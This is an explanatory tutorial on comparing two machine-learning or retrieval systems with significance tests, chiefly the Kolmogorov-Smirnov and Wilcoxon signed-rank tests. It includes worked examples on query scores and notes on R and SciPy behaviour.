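# Comparing two machine-learning systems on the same queries: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

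## Paired results and the different meanings of "no difference"

To find out which of two machine-learning systems is better, researchers usually run both on the same queries and score every answer. Here, a "query" is any test item, such as a search request, a bug report or an example to classify (the usual term in information-retrieval papers is "topic"). One system almost always has the higher average score. A significance test helps judge whether that lead could be due to the particular queries chosen.

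The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) uses the largest gap between the two systems' cumulative score distributions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test (Wilcoxon test) ranks the per-query differences by size and compares the ranks of the wins with the ranks of the losses. The main alternatives are the paired t-test, which divides the average difference by an estimate of its uncertainty, and the permutation test, which swaps the two systems' labels at random. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) cites surveys of retrieval research in which about 65% of papers use the t-test and about 25% use the Wilcoxon test. Each of these tests starts by assuming "no difference" between the systems, but what that means varies from test to test.

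### Six queries and two systems

In the following made-up example, the score is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if the system returns none.

| Query | System A | System B | d = B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
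| Mean | 0.408 | 0.517 | +0.108 |

On query 3, the first relevant result was second in System A's ranking and fourth in System B's. The last column shows d, the difference for each query. System B wins four queries, loses one and ties one.

Other scores fit the same layout:

- Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant.
- Average precision is the precision at the position of each relevant document, averaged over all the relevant documents, with 0 for any that the system missed.
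- nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is a sum of graded relevance, with a discount for lower positions, divided by the best sum any ordering could reach.
- Correct/incorrect is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Why pairing helps

Some queries are hard for everyone. Query 6 defeats System A and nearly defeats System B, while both get query 1 exactly right. An analyst who keeps the two columns of scores but forgets which query each score came from has to treat all of that spread as noise, and it is a lot of noise next to a lead of 0.108. Subtracting within each query removes what the two scores have in common:

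Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the systems tend to do well and badly on the same queries. In the table, Var(A) is 0.120, Var(B) is 0.157 and the covariance is 0.107 (a correlation of 0.78). The variance of d is therefore 0.063, whereas an unpaired analysis would use 0.277. Dividing the variance by the number of queries and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average difference. Pairing reduces the standard error from 0.215 to 0.103 and leaves the average difference at 0.108.

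Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to school exams. If one candidate scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, last year's questions may have been easier. A ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference in ability when both candidates take the same exam.

The benefit of pairing depends on the data. In *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark on which eleven coding agents attempted the same 72 tasks, the standard deviation of the mean score was 0.283 across tasks and 0.073 across agents. Scores therefore varied much more with task difficulty than with the choice of agent, and pairing removes the variation due to difficulty. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measures how much the accuracy of vision models changes on altered images. The paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance for digital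 corruptions, but 87% of it on another image set and nearly equal to it in the most extreme condition, where the models' scores on the altered images barely varied.

Both systems must also receive the same query, not just queries with the same label. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a planned experiment in which one arm transformed the code repository before the system saw it and the other arm used the original. The task names matched, but Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because subtracting paired scores can only remove difficulty that both systems shared.

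### What a p-value measures

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement of "no difference" that the test might reject. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The analyst chooses a significance threshold α, often 0.05, before the test and calls the result significant if the p-value is at or below α.

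Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to detect a real difference is a Type II error. A well-calibrated test has a Type I error rate of α. A conservative test has a lower rate but usually also less power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size.

The permutation test is the easiest way to see how a p-value works. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) explain in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* that if the two systems were actually one system, it produced both scores on every query, and the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary. With six queries, there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways to assign the labels. Swapping the labels on a query flips the sign of its d. In 24 of the 64 assignments, the average difference is at least 0.108 away from zero in either direction, so the two-sided p-value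 is 24/64, or 0.375.

The table does not show that System B is better. No pattern of wins could have been significant at 0.05, because even if System B had won all five of the queries on which the systems differ, the p-value would have been 4/64, or 0.0625.

Six queries, in other words, give almost no power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many would be enough. Take two systems whose scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each system's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the unpaired variance is 1/6 and the paired variance is 1/12, a cut of one half. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of experiments at α = 0.05, the number of queries must be about

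n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d) / δ²

which comes to roughly 730 for a difference of 0.03. With the unpaired variance the same formula gives roughly 1,450. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, point the same way: two typical models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for significance in an unpaired test and about 8 in a paired one.

The extra precision from pairing only changes the conclusion when a result was close to the significance threshold, though. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six language models on 1,497 shared questions. In an overall test of whether all six were equally accurate, accounting for the shared questions lowered the p-value from 0.013 to about 0.0005. But when the models were compared two at a time, the number of comparisons significant at 0.05 was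 5 out of 15 either way.

### Four claims that pass for "no difference"

Smucker and colleagues compared two systems from TREC, a long-running series of shared retrieval evaluations, on the same 50 queries with several significance tests. The systems' mean average precision was 0.258 and 0.206. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0138, the t-test 0.0153, the Wilcoxon test 0.0560, and the sign test, which only counts wins, 0.3222. Of these four, only the permutation test and the t-test show a significant difference at α = 0.05.

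Part of the reason is that the tests summarize the differences in different ways, so they have unequal power. The other part is that "no difference" can mean at least four things about the population of queries:

- Equal means. Both systems have the same average score. This is the same as a mean d of zero, because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages.
- A median d of zero. Neither system wins on more than half of the queries. (This concerns the median of the differences, which is not in general the difference between the two systems' median scores.)
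- Symmetry of d about zero. A win by any given amount is exactly as common as a loss by that amount.
- Equal marginal distributions. The two systems have the same spread of scores over all queries, ignoring which query each score came from.

Tiny populations are enough to show that these meanings of "no difference" are distinct. Each row below is a whole population of three equally common queries, scored by reciprocal rank.

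| Population | A's scores | B's scores | d | Equal means | Median d = 0 | d symmetric | Equal marginals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated scores | 1, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1 | −1/2, −1/2, +1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Steady against erratic | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1 | −1/2, 0, +1/2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| One gain, two ties | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 0, +1/2 | no | yes | no | no |
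| Small gains, one big loss | 1/4, 1/4, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | +1/4, +1/4, −1/2 | yes | no | no | no |

With rotated scores, System B does worse on two queries out of three, but the two score distributions are identical, so a KS test has no difference to detect, however many queries the analyst collects. The steady-against-erratic population is the reverse case. System A always puts the answer second, while System B is perfect on one query and useless on another. Users would notice this, but the paired differences are symmetric around zero, so the signed-rank test has no shift to detect. When the systems tie on most queries, the median difference is zero even though System B is better on average.

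If the differences are symmetric about zero, their median is zero and the two systems have equal means. Equal marginal distributions also imply equal means. No other claim follows from any single one, and even a zero mean and a zero median together do not guarantee symmetry. For example, the differences −0.3, −0.1, 0, +0.2 and +0.2 have a mean and median of zero but are not symmetric.

When answers are scored as correct or incorrect, the difference between A's and B's scores on a query can only be −1, 0 or +1. Equal means, symmetry of the differences about zero and equal marginals are then equivalent, and each means that the queries only A gets right are as common as the queries only B gets right. McNemar's test, available in the software library *evalci* (2026), checks this condition using the queries on which exactly one system is right.

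For other scores, the null hypothesis depends on the test. *Inference at Scale* (Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, 2023) gives it as a mean difference of zero for the t-test, a median difference of zero for the sign test, and differences symmetric around a median of zero for the Wilcoxon test. For the KS test, it is that the two systems' scores have the same marginal distribution. Urbano describes the Wilcoxon null hypothesis as a zero mean plus symmetry, so a rejection may mean only that the differences are asymmetric, even though the two systems have the same average.

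### Exchangeability

The permutation test relies on a stronger condition, exchangeability. Two systems are exchangeable if swapping their labels on any query would leave the joint distribution of their scores unchanged. B − A then has the same distribution as A − B, so d is symmetric about zero, and A's scores have the same distribution as B's. Together, symmetry and equal marginals imply the other two claims.

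The reverse does not hold. The system labels can carry information even when the differences are symmetric and the marginal distributions are equal. Suppose four equally common queries have precision at 10 of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under System A and of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 under System B. The differences (B minus A) are +0.1, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, which are symmetric, and both systems have the same set of scores. But one query scores 0 under A and 0.1 under B, and none scores 0.1 under A and 0 under B, so the labels carry information.

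Ihemelandu and Ekstrand give the permutation test's null hypothesis as identically distributed scores, which is a little too loose. The scores in the rotated population are identically distributed, but randomly flipping signs would treat System B as equally likely to win or lose by 1/2, and it never wins by 1/2. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, more exactly base the test on exchangeability, as *evalci* does. Two quite different systems can have equal means without being exchangeable, so a rejection strictly shows only that swapping the system labels would change the joint distribution of scores, not that the means differ.

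### Queries as independent draws

An analyst who uses any of these tests to draw a conclusion about future queries must also assume that the queries in the set are independent draws from the population of interest. Miller imagines an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions from which the test set is a random sample. No p-value can show whether the set resembles the queries that real users will send.

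The permutation test is a partial exception. Smucker and colleagues point out that its null hypothesis does not require random sampling, but without random sampling the conclusion applies only to the queries tested. That is sometimes enough, as in Wang's example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public, where the aim is to answer those particular questions correctly.

Independence fails when queries come in related groups, such as several bug reports from one project. In the extreme case, the queries are copies. If each of the six queries in the first table appeared ten times, System B's lead would stay at 0.108, but its standard error would fall from 0.103 to 0.030. The t-test would then give a p-value below 0.001, even though the sixty rows contain no more information than the original six.

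## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test: comparing two score distributions

The KS test requires the scores within each list to be independent of one another, and the two lists to be independent of each other. It is therefore appropriate when each system answers its own separate set of queries.

### The largest gap between two curves

A system's empirical distribution function, F(x), is the share of its scores that are at or below x. Plotted against x, it climbs from 0 to 1 in steps, with a step at each observed score. The KS statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two systems' curves:

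D = sup |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

The supremum, sup, is just the maximum here, because the gap changes only at observed scores and there are finitely many of those.

Suppose an analyst randomly assigns five of ten queries to System A and the other five to System B, then scores the answers by nDCG. Sorting all ten scores together makes D easy to find by hand.

| Score | System | F_A | F_B | F_A − F_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
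| 0.21 | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.34 | A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.38 | B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.42 | A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.6** |
| 0.61 | B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.67 | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.78 | A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.83 | B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

D is 0.6. Four of System A's five scores are at or below 0.55, compared with one of System B's.

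*Off-Label Smirnov* (Simonsohn, 2024) describes D as the result of trying every possible cut-off. Each cut-off gives the share of each system's scores that fall below it, and D is the largest difference between the two shares. Choosing a cut-off this way would normally produce too many false positives, but the p-value for D is calculated to account for this search.

Simonsohn also points out that D puts a lower limit on something the experiment never observed directly. If "pass" means scoring above 0.55, System B passes 80% of its queries and System A passes 20%. Even if B would pass every query that A passes, there must be another 60% that B passes and A fails. So B would outscore A on at least 60% of queries, if the two query sets come from the same population and the observed shares are accurate. (With five queries each, they are very rough.)

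D depends only on the order of the pooled scores, so applying the same increasing transformation to both samples leaves it unchanged, as Bubeliny notes in *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011). Such a transformation can, however, reverse which system has the higher mean. If A scores 0.4 and 0.6 and B scores 0.1 and 0.8, A has the higher mean, 0.50 against 0.45. If every score is squared, B has the higher mean, 0.325 against 0.26, while D is 0.5 in both cases. Because D uses only the order, it ignores the size of a lead. In the table, raising System B's top score from 0.90 to 1.00 would not change D.

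### How large a gap chance can produce

Under the null hypothesis, all ten scores come from one continuous distribution, so the labels A and B appear in random order down the sorted list. There are C(10, 5) = 252 equally likely orders, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The p-value is the share of these orders that give a D of at least 0.6.

Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values...*, treats each order as a path across a grid, which avoids listing all 252. In the grid below, a path starts at the top left, moves right for each A and moves down for each B. Each cell holds the number of paths to it that keep the gap below 0.6. That number is the sum of the numbers in the cells to the left and above, or 0 if the gap at the cell is 0.6 or more.

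| B scores so far | 0 A | 1 A | 2 A | 3 A | 4 A | 5 A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 27 | 54 | 81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 81 | 162 |

The gap is at least 0.6 in 90 of the 252 orders, so the p-value is 90/252, or 0.357. With only five scores per system, a gap this large often arises by chance.

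The same method works for unequal sample sizes. For two samples of equal size n without ties, there is also a closed formula, which Gnedenko and Korolyuk published in 1952 and Wei and Dudley (2011) restate in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*:

P(D ≥ k/n) = 2[C(2n, n−k) − C(2n, n−2k) + C(2n, n−3k) − …] / C(2n, n)

The sum stops when the second number in a bracket would be negative. C(2n, n−k) counts the orders in which A's curve is at some point k steps above B's, and doubling it adds those in which B's is k steps above A's. The remaining terms correct for orders in which both happen. With n = 5 and k = 3, the formula gives 2 × 45/252, the same 0.357.

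With ten scores per system, the p-value is 0.052 at D = 0.6 and 0.012 at D = 0.7. D cannot take a value between these, so a test at α = 0.05 rejects only when D is at least 0.7, and its actual Type I error rate is 1.2%. The steps between p-values are smaller in larger samples but still matter. For two samples of 50, Bubeliny gives p-values of 0.0678 at D = 0.26 and 0.0392 at D = 0.28. Wei and Dudley note that, with equal sample sizes, the test needs at least four scores per system to reject at 0.05. When the two lists are completely separated, the p-value is 2/20 (0.1) with three scores each and 2/70 (0.029) with four.

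For large samples, the p-value approaches

2(e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …), where λ = D·√(nm/(n+m))

and n and m are the two sample sizes. When the p-value is small, almost all of it comes from the first term. Setting 2e^(−2λ²) to 0.05 gives λ = 1.358, so D is significant at 5% when it is at least

1.358·√((n+m)/(nm))

This limit is about 0.27 for two samples of 50, 0.19 for two of 100 and 0.06 for two of 1,000. The smaller sample mostly determines the limit. With 50 queries for one system and 200 for the other, it is 0.21, and adding more queries for the second system alone cannot bring it below 0.19.

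The large-sample formula can be inaccurate. In 1957, Hodges checked it in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test* for p-values between 0.002 and 0.05. With 12 observations in each sample, the relative error was at most 23%. With 12 in one sample and 13 in the other, it was between 38% and 180%. Wei and Dudley found smaller errors in larger samples. For any two unequal sample sizes from 101 to 200, a p-value of 0.05 or less from the formula is at least 5% too large.

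Exact p-values now take little computation, so there is seldom a reason to rely on the large-sample approximation. Only the version of the KS test that uses this approximation needs large samples, although Konstantinou, Mrkvička and Myllymäki (2024), in *The power of visualizing distributional differences*, describe the KS test in general as an asymptotic test that needs them. Software defaults differ. SciPy's *ks_2samp* attempts the exact calculation when both samples have fewer than 10,000 scores. R's *ks.test* uses it only when the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000, so two samples of 100 get the approximation unless the analyst asks for the exact version.

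### What the test detects, and where it is weak

Given enough data, the KS test detects any difference between two distributions, including differences in location, spread or shape. Simonsohn's examples include unequal variances and unequal shares of exact zeros, which a t-test is not designed to detect. The steady system (always 1/2) and the erratic one (0, 1/2 or 1 equally often) have equal means, but the largest gap between their curves is 1/3. If the systems are run on separate query sets, an observed gap of that size is significant at the 5% level with 34 or more queries per system.

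The KS test can detect any kind of difference between two distributions, but it is usually less powerful than a test designed for one particular kind. Hodges calls it "not very powerful" against a simple shift, where one distribution is the other moved up or down. Suppose two systems' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, their means are 0.3 standard deviations apart, and each system answers 200 queries. An unpaired t-test detects this difference in about 85% of experiments. The largest gap between the two population curves is only 0.12, below the 5% limit of 0.136 for D, so the KS test rejects only when chance pushes the observed gap past that limit.

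The KS test is also weak at detecting differences in the tails. At a point with a share p of all scores below it, the variance of the gap due to chance is p(1−p)(1/n + 1/m), which is largest in the middle of the distribution, where p is one half. The test applies the same limit to the gap at every point, and because that limit has to allow for the larger chance variation in the middle, it is too high for the tails.

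This matters for evaluation because people often care about rare failures. If System A scores 0 on 2% of queries, System B scores 0 on 10%, and they are otherwise alike, D should be around 0.08. A gap of that size is significant at the 5% level only with about 580 queries per system. Comparing the two failure rates directly takes about 70 per system, by the usual normal approximation.

Some variants of the KS test are more sensitive in the tails. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values...* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) describes a weighted version that divides each gap by √(E(1−E)), where E is the share of the pooled scores at or below that point. It also covers the Kuiper test, which adds the largest gap in A's favour to the largest gap in B's favour and is about equally sensitive everywhere. Konstantinou and colleagues propose permutation tests that use the whole curve of gaps, which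 had more power than the KS test in every setting they simulated. An analyst would need to choose any of these tests before seeing the scores.

A significant D does not show which system is better, because the curves can cross. A plot of F_A(x) − F_B(x) with horizontal lines at plus and minus the 5% limit shows which scores are responsible for a significant result. As Konstantinou and colleagues explain, the test rejects if the curve leaves the band between these lines at any point. SciPy also returns the score at which the largest gap occurs and the gap's sign. In one-sided versions of the test, "greater" in both R and SciPy refers to the distribution function, and the system with the greater function has the *lower* scores.

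### Independence and tied scores

GraphPad's *Analysis checklist* illustrates dependence within a sample with six measurements from two animals, three from each. The same problem occurs in machine learning when someone runs a language model three times on each of 100 queries and enters all 300 scores. Averaging the three runs for each query first leaves 100 usable scores. The two samples are dependent on each other whenever both systems answer the same queries, and GraphPad suggests the Wilcoxon test instead for matched data. Software cannot check for either kind of dependence. It also accepts lists of unequal length, so it returns a p-value even when dropped queries have shortened one of them.

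The standard p-value also assumes continuous scores, which never tie, but evaluation scores often do. Precision at 10 has eleven possible values, reciprocal rank can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and correct/incorrect scoring has two.

Ties make the standard p-value too large. If three A scores and three B scores all equal 0.5, both curves jump at the same point, and only the gap after all six scores counts. The standard null distribution includes the orders the six scores could take if they were all different. Some of these orders, such as AAABBB, produce a large gap partway through, which cannot occur when the scores are tied. Including these gaps overstates how often chance produces a large D, which makes the test conservative.

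An example in R's documentation compares the lists 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, for which D is 3/7. If ties are ignored, 432 of the 792 possible orders have a gap at least this large, which gives a p-value of 0.545. Checking the gap only after each group of tied scores reduces the count to 192 and the p-value to 0.242.

More data does not remove the error that ties cause in the continuous formula's p-value. Dimitrova and colleagues worked through a case in which half of the pooled scores tie at the lowest value, a fifth tie at the highest and the rest are distinct. A retrieval system's scores look roughly like this when it fails on many queries and gets many others exactly right. For a gap with λ = 1, the continuous formula gives a p-value of 0.27, while the p-value that accounts for the ties was about 0.17 at every total sample size from 2,500 to a million.

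Correct/incorrect scores are the extreme case, because D is then the difference between the two accuracies. With 100 queries per system, the standard KS test needs a difference of 20 percentage points for significance at the 5% level, while a test of two proportions needs about 14 when the accuracies are near 50%. If both systems have a true accuracy of 50%, the KS test's Type I error rate is about 0.6% rather than 5%.

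A permutation p-value removes this error for independent samples. Konstantinou and colleagues give the steps:

1. Compute D for the observed scores.
2. Pool all the scores, draw n of them at random without replacement as a new sample A, and let the other m form a new sample B.
3. Compute D again, and repeat many times.
4. Find the share of all these values of D, including the observed one, that are at least as large as the observed one.

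The shuffled data sets contain the same ties as the real one, so the test compares the observed gap only with gaps that are possible given those ties. The p-value can still take only certain values, which can make the test slightly conservative. This shuffle can move any score to either sample, whereas the permutation test for paired results only swaps the two labels within a query.

Dimitrova and colleagues extend the path count to get the exact permutation p-value for any pattern of ties, without random shuffling. Their R function *KS2sample* computes it, as does R's own *ks.test* below its size boundary. SciPy's documentation describes the test for continuous data and cites Hodges's method, which has no correction for ties, so SciPy's "exact" p-values are exact only when no scores tie.

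### Questions that suit the test

The KS test suits a live trial that randomly assigns each user to one of two search engines. No query reaches both engines, so the scores are unpaired, and random assignment makes the two sets of queries comparable. If the trial records several queries per user, the analyst should first reduce them to one score per user. The KS test can then show whether the engines' score distributions differ, even if their averages are the same.

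Without random assignment, a large D could come from the systems or from the queries, as with the candidates who sat different exams.

The test can also help check whether queries have become harder, if an analyst runs the same unchanged system on random samples of 400 queries from January and 400 from June. Suppose scores rarely tie and the gap between the two cumulative distributions is largest at a score of 0.2, with 30% of January's scores and 42% of June's at or below it. D is then 0.12, λ is 1.70 and the p-value is about 0.006. If the document collection and scoring method also stayed the same, the queries must have changed.

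Response times also suit the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because they are close to continuous and a change in their spread can matter as much as a change in their average. An analyst could compare two servers that handle separate, randomly assigned requests, as long as neither server develops a backlog that slows many consecutive requests.

### The one-sample test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also has a one-sample version, which tests whether a single list of scores fits a fixed theoretical distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It measures the largest gap between the empirical distribution function of the scores and the theoretical one. For large samples, its 5% critical value is 1.358/√n, where n is the number of scores.

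The curve must be chosen without using the data being tested. Petersen (2016), in *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval*, compared the lengths of 120 tweets with two curves fitted to those same lengths. The largest gap was 0.043 for a normal curve and 0.261 for an exponential one. The usual limit for 120 observations, 0.124, does not apply here because fitting a curve to the data makes the gap smaller. The exponential curve's gap still exceeds that limit, but the normal curve's small gap is much weaker evidence of a good fit than it appears.

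Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary*, measured how much the test is distorted by estimating the curve's parameters from the sample being tested. They simulated 2,000 samples of 100 normally distributed values and tested each at a nominal 5% level. With the true mean and standard deviation, the test rejected 5.1% of the samples. With a mean and standard deviation estimated from each sample, it rejected 0.0%. Generating new samples from the fitted curve and refitting the curve to each one brought the rate back to 4.4%.

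An analyst may well check whether per-query differences are normal enough for a t-test by running a one-sample KS test with the observed mean and standard deviation. With the standard limit, this test will miss many real departures from normality.

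## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test: ranking the per-query differences

The Wilcoxon test replaces each per-query difference, d, with its rank in order of size, so a large win counts for more than a small one, but not in proportion to its size. Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945. According to Urbano, he wanted to simplify calculations before computers, not to protect against scores that are not normally distributed.

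### From eight differences to a p-value

Suppose two systems have the following average precision on eight queries.

| Query | System A | System B | d = B − A | Rank of the size of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | +0.14 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.39 | +0.21 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.79 | +0.05 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.07 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.17 | +0.09 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.57 | +0.17 | 7 |
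| 8 | 0.27 | 0.38 | +0.11 | 5 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract A's score from B's on each query.
2. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W+.

Here W+ is 6 + 8 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 5 = 32, and W−, the sum of the ranks of the two losses, is 4. The two sums always total n(n+1)/2, or 36 for eight queries, so either one determines the other. For a two-sided test, SciPy reports the smaller sum. R subtracts the second list from the first and reports the rank sum of the positive differences, so it can give 32 or 4 for the same data, depending on which list comes first.

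If the differences are symmetric about zero, each is as likely to be negative as positive. With eight differences there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. W− is 4 or less in seven of them: the one with no losses, the four with a single loss of rank 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the two with losses of ranks 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. Another seven patterns are as extreme in A's favour, so the two-sided p-value is 14/256, or 0.055.

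The Wilcoxon test is the permutation test with ranks in place of the differences. On these eight queries, the permutation test on the average difference happens to give the same p-value. The sign test, which counts wins and losses but ignores their size, gives 74/256, or 0.289, because six wins out of eight are not unusual. The Wilcoxon p-value is much lower because both losses are small.

Using ranks limits the influence of any one query. If System B had scored 0.99 on query 3, its average lead would rise from 0.085 to 0.16, but W+ would still be 32. The t-test's p-value would rise from 0.039 to 0.14, because one very large difference increases the estimated uncertainty by a larger factor than it increases the lead.

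The possible p-values are widely spaced in small samples. With eight queries, the two closest to 0.05 are 0.055 and 10/256, or 0.039, so a test at α = 0.05 has a Type I error rate of 3.9%. With five or fewer non-zero differences, the test cannot reject the null hypothesis at 0.05.

Listing every sign pattern soon becomes impractical, since 40 queries have about a trillion. Software instead builds up the count one rank at a time. Let c(n, w) be the number of ways to choose ranks from 1 to n that add up to w. Each choice either leaves out rank n or includes it, so

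c(n, w) = c(n−1, w) + c(n−1, w−n)

In R, the function *wilcox.test* runs the signed-rank test on paired scores only if the call includes *paired = TRUE*, according to R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*. Otherwise, it runs the rank-sum test for independent samples, which gives a p-value of about 0.5 on the eight queries above.

### The normal approximation and tied differences

For larger samples, software often uses a normal distribution for W+. Under the null hypothesis, rank i is part of W+ with probability one half, so it contributes i/2 to the mean and i²/4 to the variance. Summing over all n ranks gives

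mean = n(n+1)/4

variance = n(n+1)(2n+1)/24

For the eight queries, W+ has a mean of 18 and a variance of 51. The observed W+ is therefore 14/√51 = 1.9604 standard deviations above its mean, which gives a p-value of 0.04995. The exact p-value was 0.055, so the approximation puts the result just below the 0.05 threshold instead of just above it. A continuity correction, which moves W+ half a unit towards its mean because W+ takes only whole-number values, gives 0.059. R applies this correction by default, but SciPy does not.

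As the number of queries grows, the normal approximation improves faster near the middle of the distribution than in the tails. In SciPy's example, which takes the height differences of 15 pairs of corn plants from Wilcoxon's 1945 paper, the exact p-value is 0.0413 and the approximate one is 0.0409. For a result far in the tail, such as System B winning all 20 queries, the exact p-value is about 0.000002 and the approximate one is about 0.00009. This gap makes no difference at α = 0.05, but it can when an analyst compares many systems and needs a much stricter threshold.

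*Errors in wilcox family functions*, a message to R's developers, reported these distorted tails and suggested an Edgeworth expansion, which adds correction terms to the normal curve. R now offers up to three such terms. *R 4.6.1 is released* (Dalgaard, 2026) lists a fix for a factor missing from that calculation, so the option is best used with version 4.6.1 or later.

Differences of equal size each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise take. Urbano's example has differences of −0.4, −0.1, +0.4 and +0.8. The two differences of size 0.4 would take ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5, and W+ is 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. Such ties are common in evaluation because some measures allow few distinct differences. Urbano counts 21 for precision at 10 and 95 for reciprocal rank over the first ten results.

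The exact method still works with ties, as long as the software counts sign patterns using the shared ranks. In the normal approximation, each group of t tied differences reduces the variance by (t³ − t)/48. For Urbano's four differences, the variance falls from 7.5 to 7.375.

Floating-point rounding error can break ties between differences that should be equal. Moving the first relevant result from position 3 to position 2 raises reciprocal rank by 1/6, and so does moving it from 6 to 3. But in standard floating-point arithmetic, 1/2 − 1/3 comes out slightly larger than 1/3 − 1/6, so software may give the two differences separate ranks. SciPy's documentation has a four-pair example in which this error changes the one-sided p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625. It recommends computing and rounding the differences before passing them to the test. R's development version now rounds to seven digits by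 default when it looks for ties and near-zero differences (R Project, 2026).

### What the test responds to

The null hypothesis is symmetry about zero, but W+ is more sensitive to some kinds of asymmetry than to others because it equals the number of pairs of differences with a positive sum, where each difference is also paired with itself. This follows from how the differences are ranked. The rank of a positive difference is the number of differences no larger than it in size, including itself, and adding any one of those to it gives a positive sum.

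The eight queries make 36 such pairs. Four have a negative sum: −0.02 with itself, −0.07 with itself, −0.02 with −0.07, and −0.07 with +0.05. The other 32 have a positive sum, and the number of positive pairs equals W+.

With many queries, the result therefore depends on whether the sum of two randomly chosen differences is positive as often as it is negative. This balance holds for any distribution symmetric about zero, but also for some that are not. Suppose the differences +0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and +0.8 are equally common in the population. System B is better by 0.1 on average, yet the sum of two random differences is positive exactly half the time. On average, W+ is then no higher than it would be if the differences were symmetric about zero, however many queries the analyst collects.

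The test can also favour a system that loses on most queries. In the rotated scores from the first section, d is −1/2 on two queries out of three and +1 on the third, so B loses on most queries even though the systems have equal means. Two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum with probability 5/9, because one win outweighs one loss. The test will therefore reject in B's favour if the sample is large enough.

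SciPy's documentation interprets its corn-plant result as evidence that the median difference is positive, which requires the distribution of differences to be symmetric. For the rotated scores, the median difference is −1/2, so interpreting a significant result the same way would give the wrong direction. Without symmetry, the test's false-positive rate when the means are equal can also grow with the number of queries.

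### The Hodges-Lehmann estimate

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is the measure that matches the Wilcoxon test, and it gives the size of the difference, which a p-value does not. To calculate it, an analyst averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and finds the median of those averages.

For the eight queries, the 18th and 19th smallest of the 36 averages are 0.090 and 0.095, so the Hodges-Lehmann estimate is their midpoint, 0.0925. It lies between the mean difference, 0.085, and the median difference, 0.10, though this is not always the case.

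In R's terminology, this is an estimate of the pseudomedian, which is the median of (u + v)/2, where u and v are two independent draws from the distribution of differences. If that distribution is symmetric, the pseudomedian, the median and the mean (when it exists) are equal. Otherwise they can differ, so an analyst who cares about average performance should report the mean difference.

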